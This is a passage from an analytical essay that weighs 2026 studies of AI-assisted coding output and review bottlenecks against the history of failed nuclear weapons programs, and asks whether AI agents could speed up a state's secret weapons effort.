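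*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) found a similar gap between use and output. According to its data page, AI writes an estimated 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States but has raised quarterly output of online code by only 3.6 percent.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one company whose technology chief ordered engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in finished code changes per engineer. Among the 802 developers studied, monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 changes to 44.3, but did not double until the tenth month. The order had little immediate effect. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer began using AI and then kept growing with use, and the company did not limit what developers could spend on the tools. After allowing for changes that affected everyone,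 the estimated gain within individual developers was 1.46 times.

Reviewers could not keep up with the extra work. The number of code changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to check. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that drew a written reviewer comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers took over much of the checking. The company's short-term indicators of quality did not get worse, but its target counted finished changes and would not have revealed the drop in human review. He and his co-authors cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

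### Why the comparison is weak

These results suggest that AI speeds up an organization only as far as the people around it can absorb the extra work. A weapons program is limited by, among other things, scarce materials, a shortage of experienced reviewers and plants that take years to build. If a ruler ordered his laboratories to use AI and judged them by how many reports they wrote, the number of reports might rise without the program making progress.

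But neither software study is much help in estimating how long a secret program would take. The companies and developers wanted many products, whereas a weapons program needs one that works, and 30 percent more releases does not mean that a single large project would finish sooner. Programmers can undo a bad change in minutes, while a mistake in a plant can set the work back by months, so neglecting checks would be more dangerous there. Neither study randomly assigned people to use AI. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software, and He and colleagues consider the company they studied an upper bound because it was enthusiastic about AI and had many new projects.

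The political differences are probably even larger. The engineers at that company could tell a manager that a target was unrealistic, or leave for another employer. Nobody has measured what happens when a reviewer risks prison for rejecting a piece of work.

Some of the differences could make AI more useful to a weak state. Demirer and his co-authors found larger effects for less active developers, so organizations with little capacity might have the most to gain. Companies also have an incentive to reorganize around AI. Demirer told Eastwood that AI can clear bottlenecks that do not depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Purchasing forms and meeting notes may be bottlenecks of this kind, but deciding whether an unfamiliar machine is safe to run requires such knowledge.

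### Agents that do more of the work

AI agents could take over some of the human stages in the model above. By April 2026, AI wrote about 90 percent of the code changes at the company that He and his co-authors studied, and automated systems reviewed 84 percent of them. If agents became good enough to plan, calculate and check each other's results, a program would be limited by whatever still required people, buildings and political decisions. The table applies this reasoning to failures from earlier programs, assuming agents considerably more capable than today's.

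| Historical failure | What agents might have changed | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Perón's trust in Richter, 1951 | A prompt technical objection | He would have had to ask for it and believe it |
| Kamel's 45-day deadline for Iraq's first centrifuge | A realistic schedule, without anyone having to risk giving it | Kamel could have ignored the schedule |
| Iraq's exaggerated report, 1990 | A comparison with plant records | Frightened staff would have kept the records |
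| Libya's lost records and idle equipment | Inventories and training plans that survived reorganization | Unreliable power, missing parts and absent technicians |
| Yugoslav scientists leaving for the West | Less need for some of the people who left | Nobody to run the equipment or judge the results |
| Israel's bombing of Syria's reactor, 2007 | Nothing | No reactor |

AI agents would probably have helped most in Libya, where the failures were largely administrative, though the plant was also incomplete. In Iraq, an agent's estimate would have protected the scientists only if Kamel had respected it.

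In earlier programs, scientists and managers sometimes kept a ruler's bad ideas from doing harm, as Nie Rongzhen did in China. Replacing them with AI agents might also remove that protection. An agent that follows instructions might carry out a foolish order that an experienced engineer would have delayed, softened or quietly ignored. Developers could train agents to object, but the ruler would still decide whether to listen, and he could punish the official who brought him the objection.
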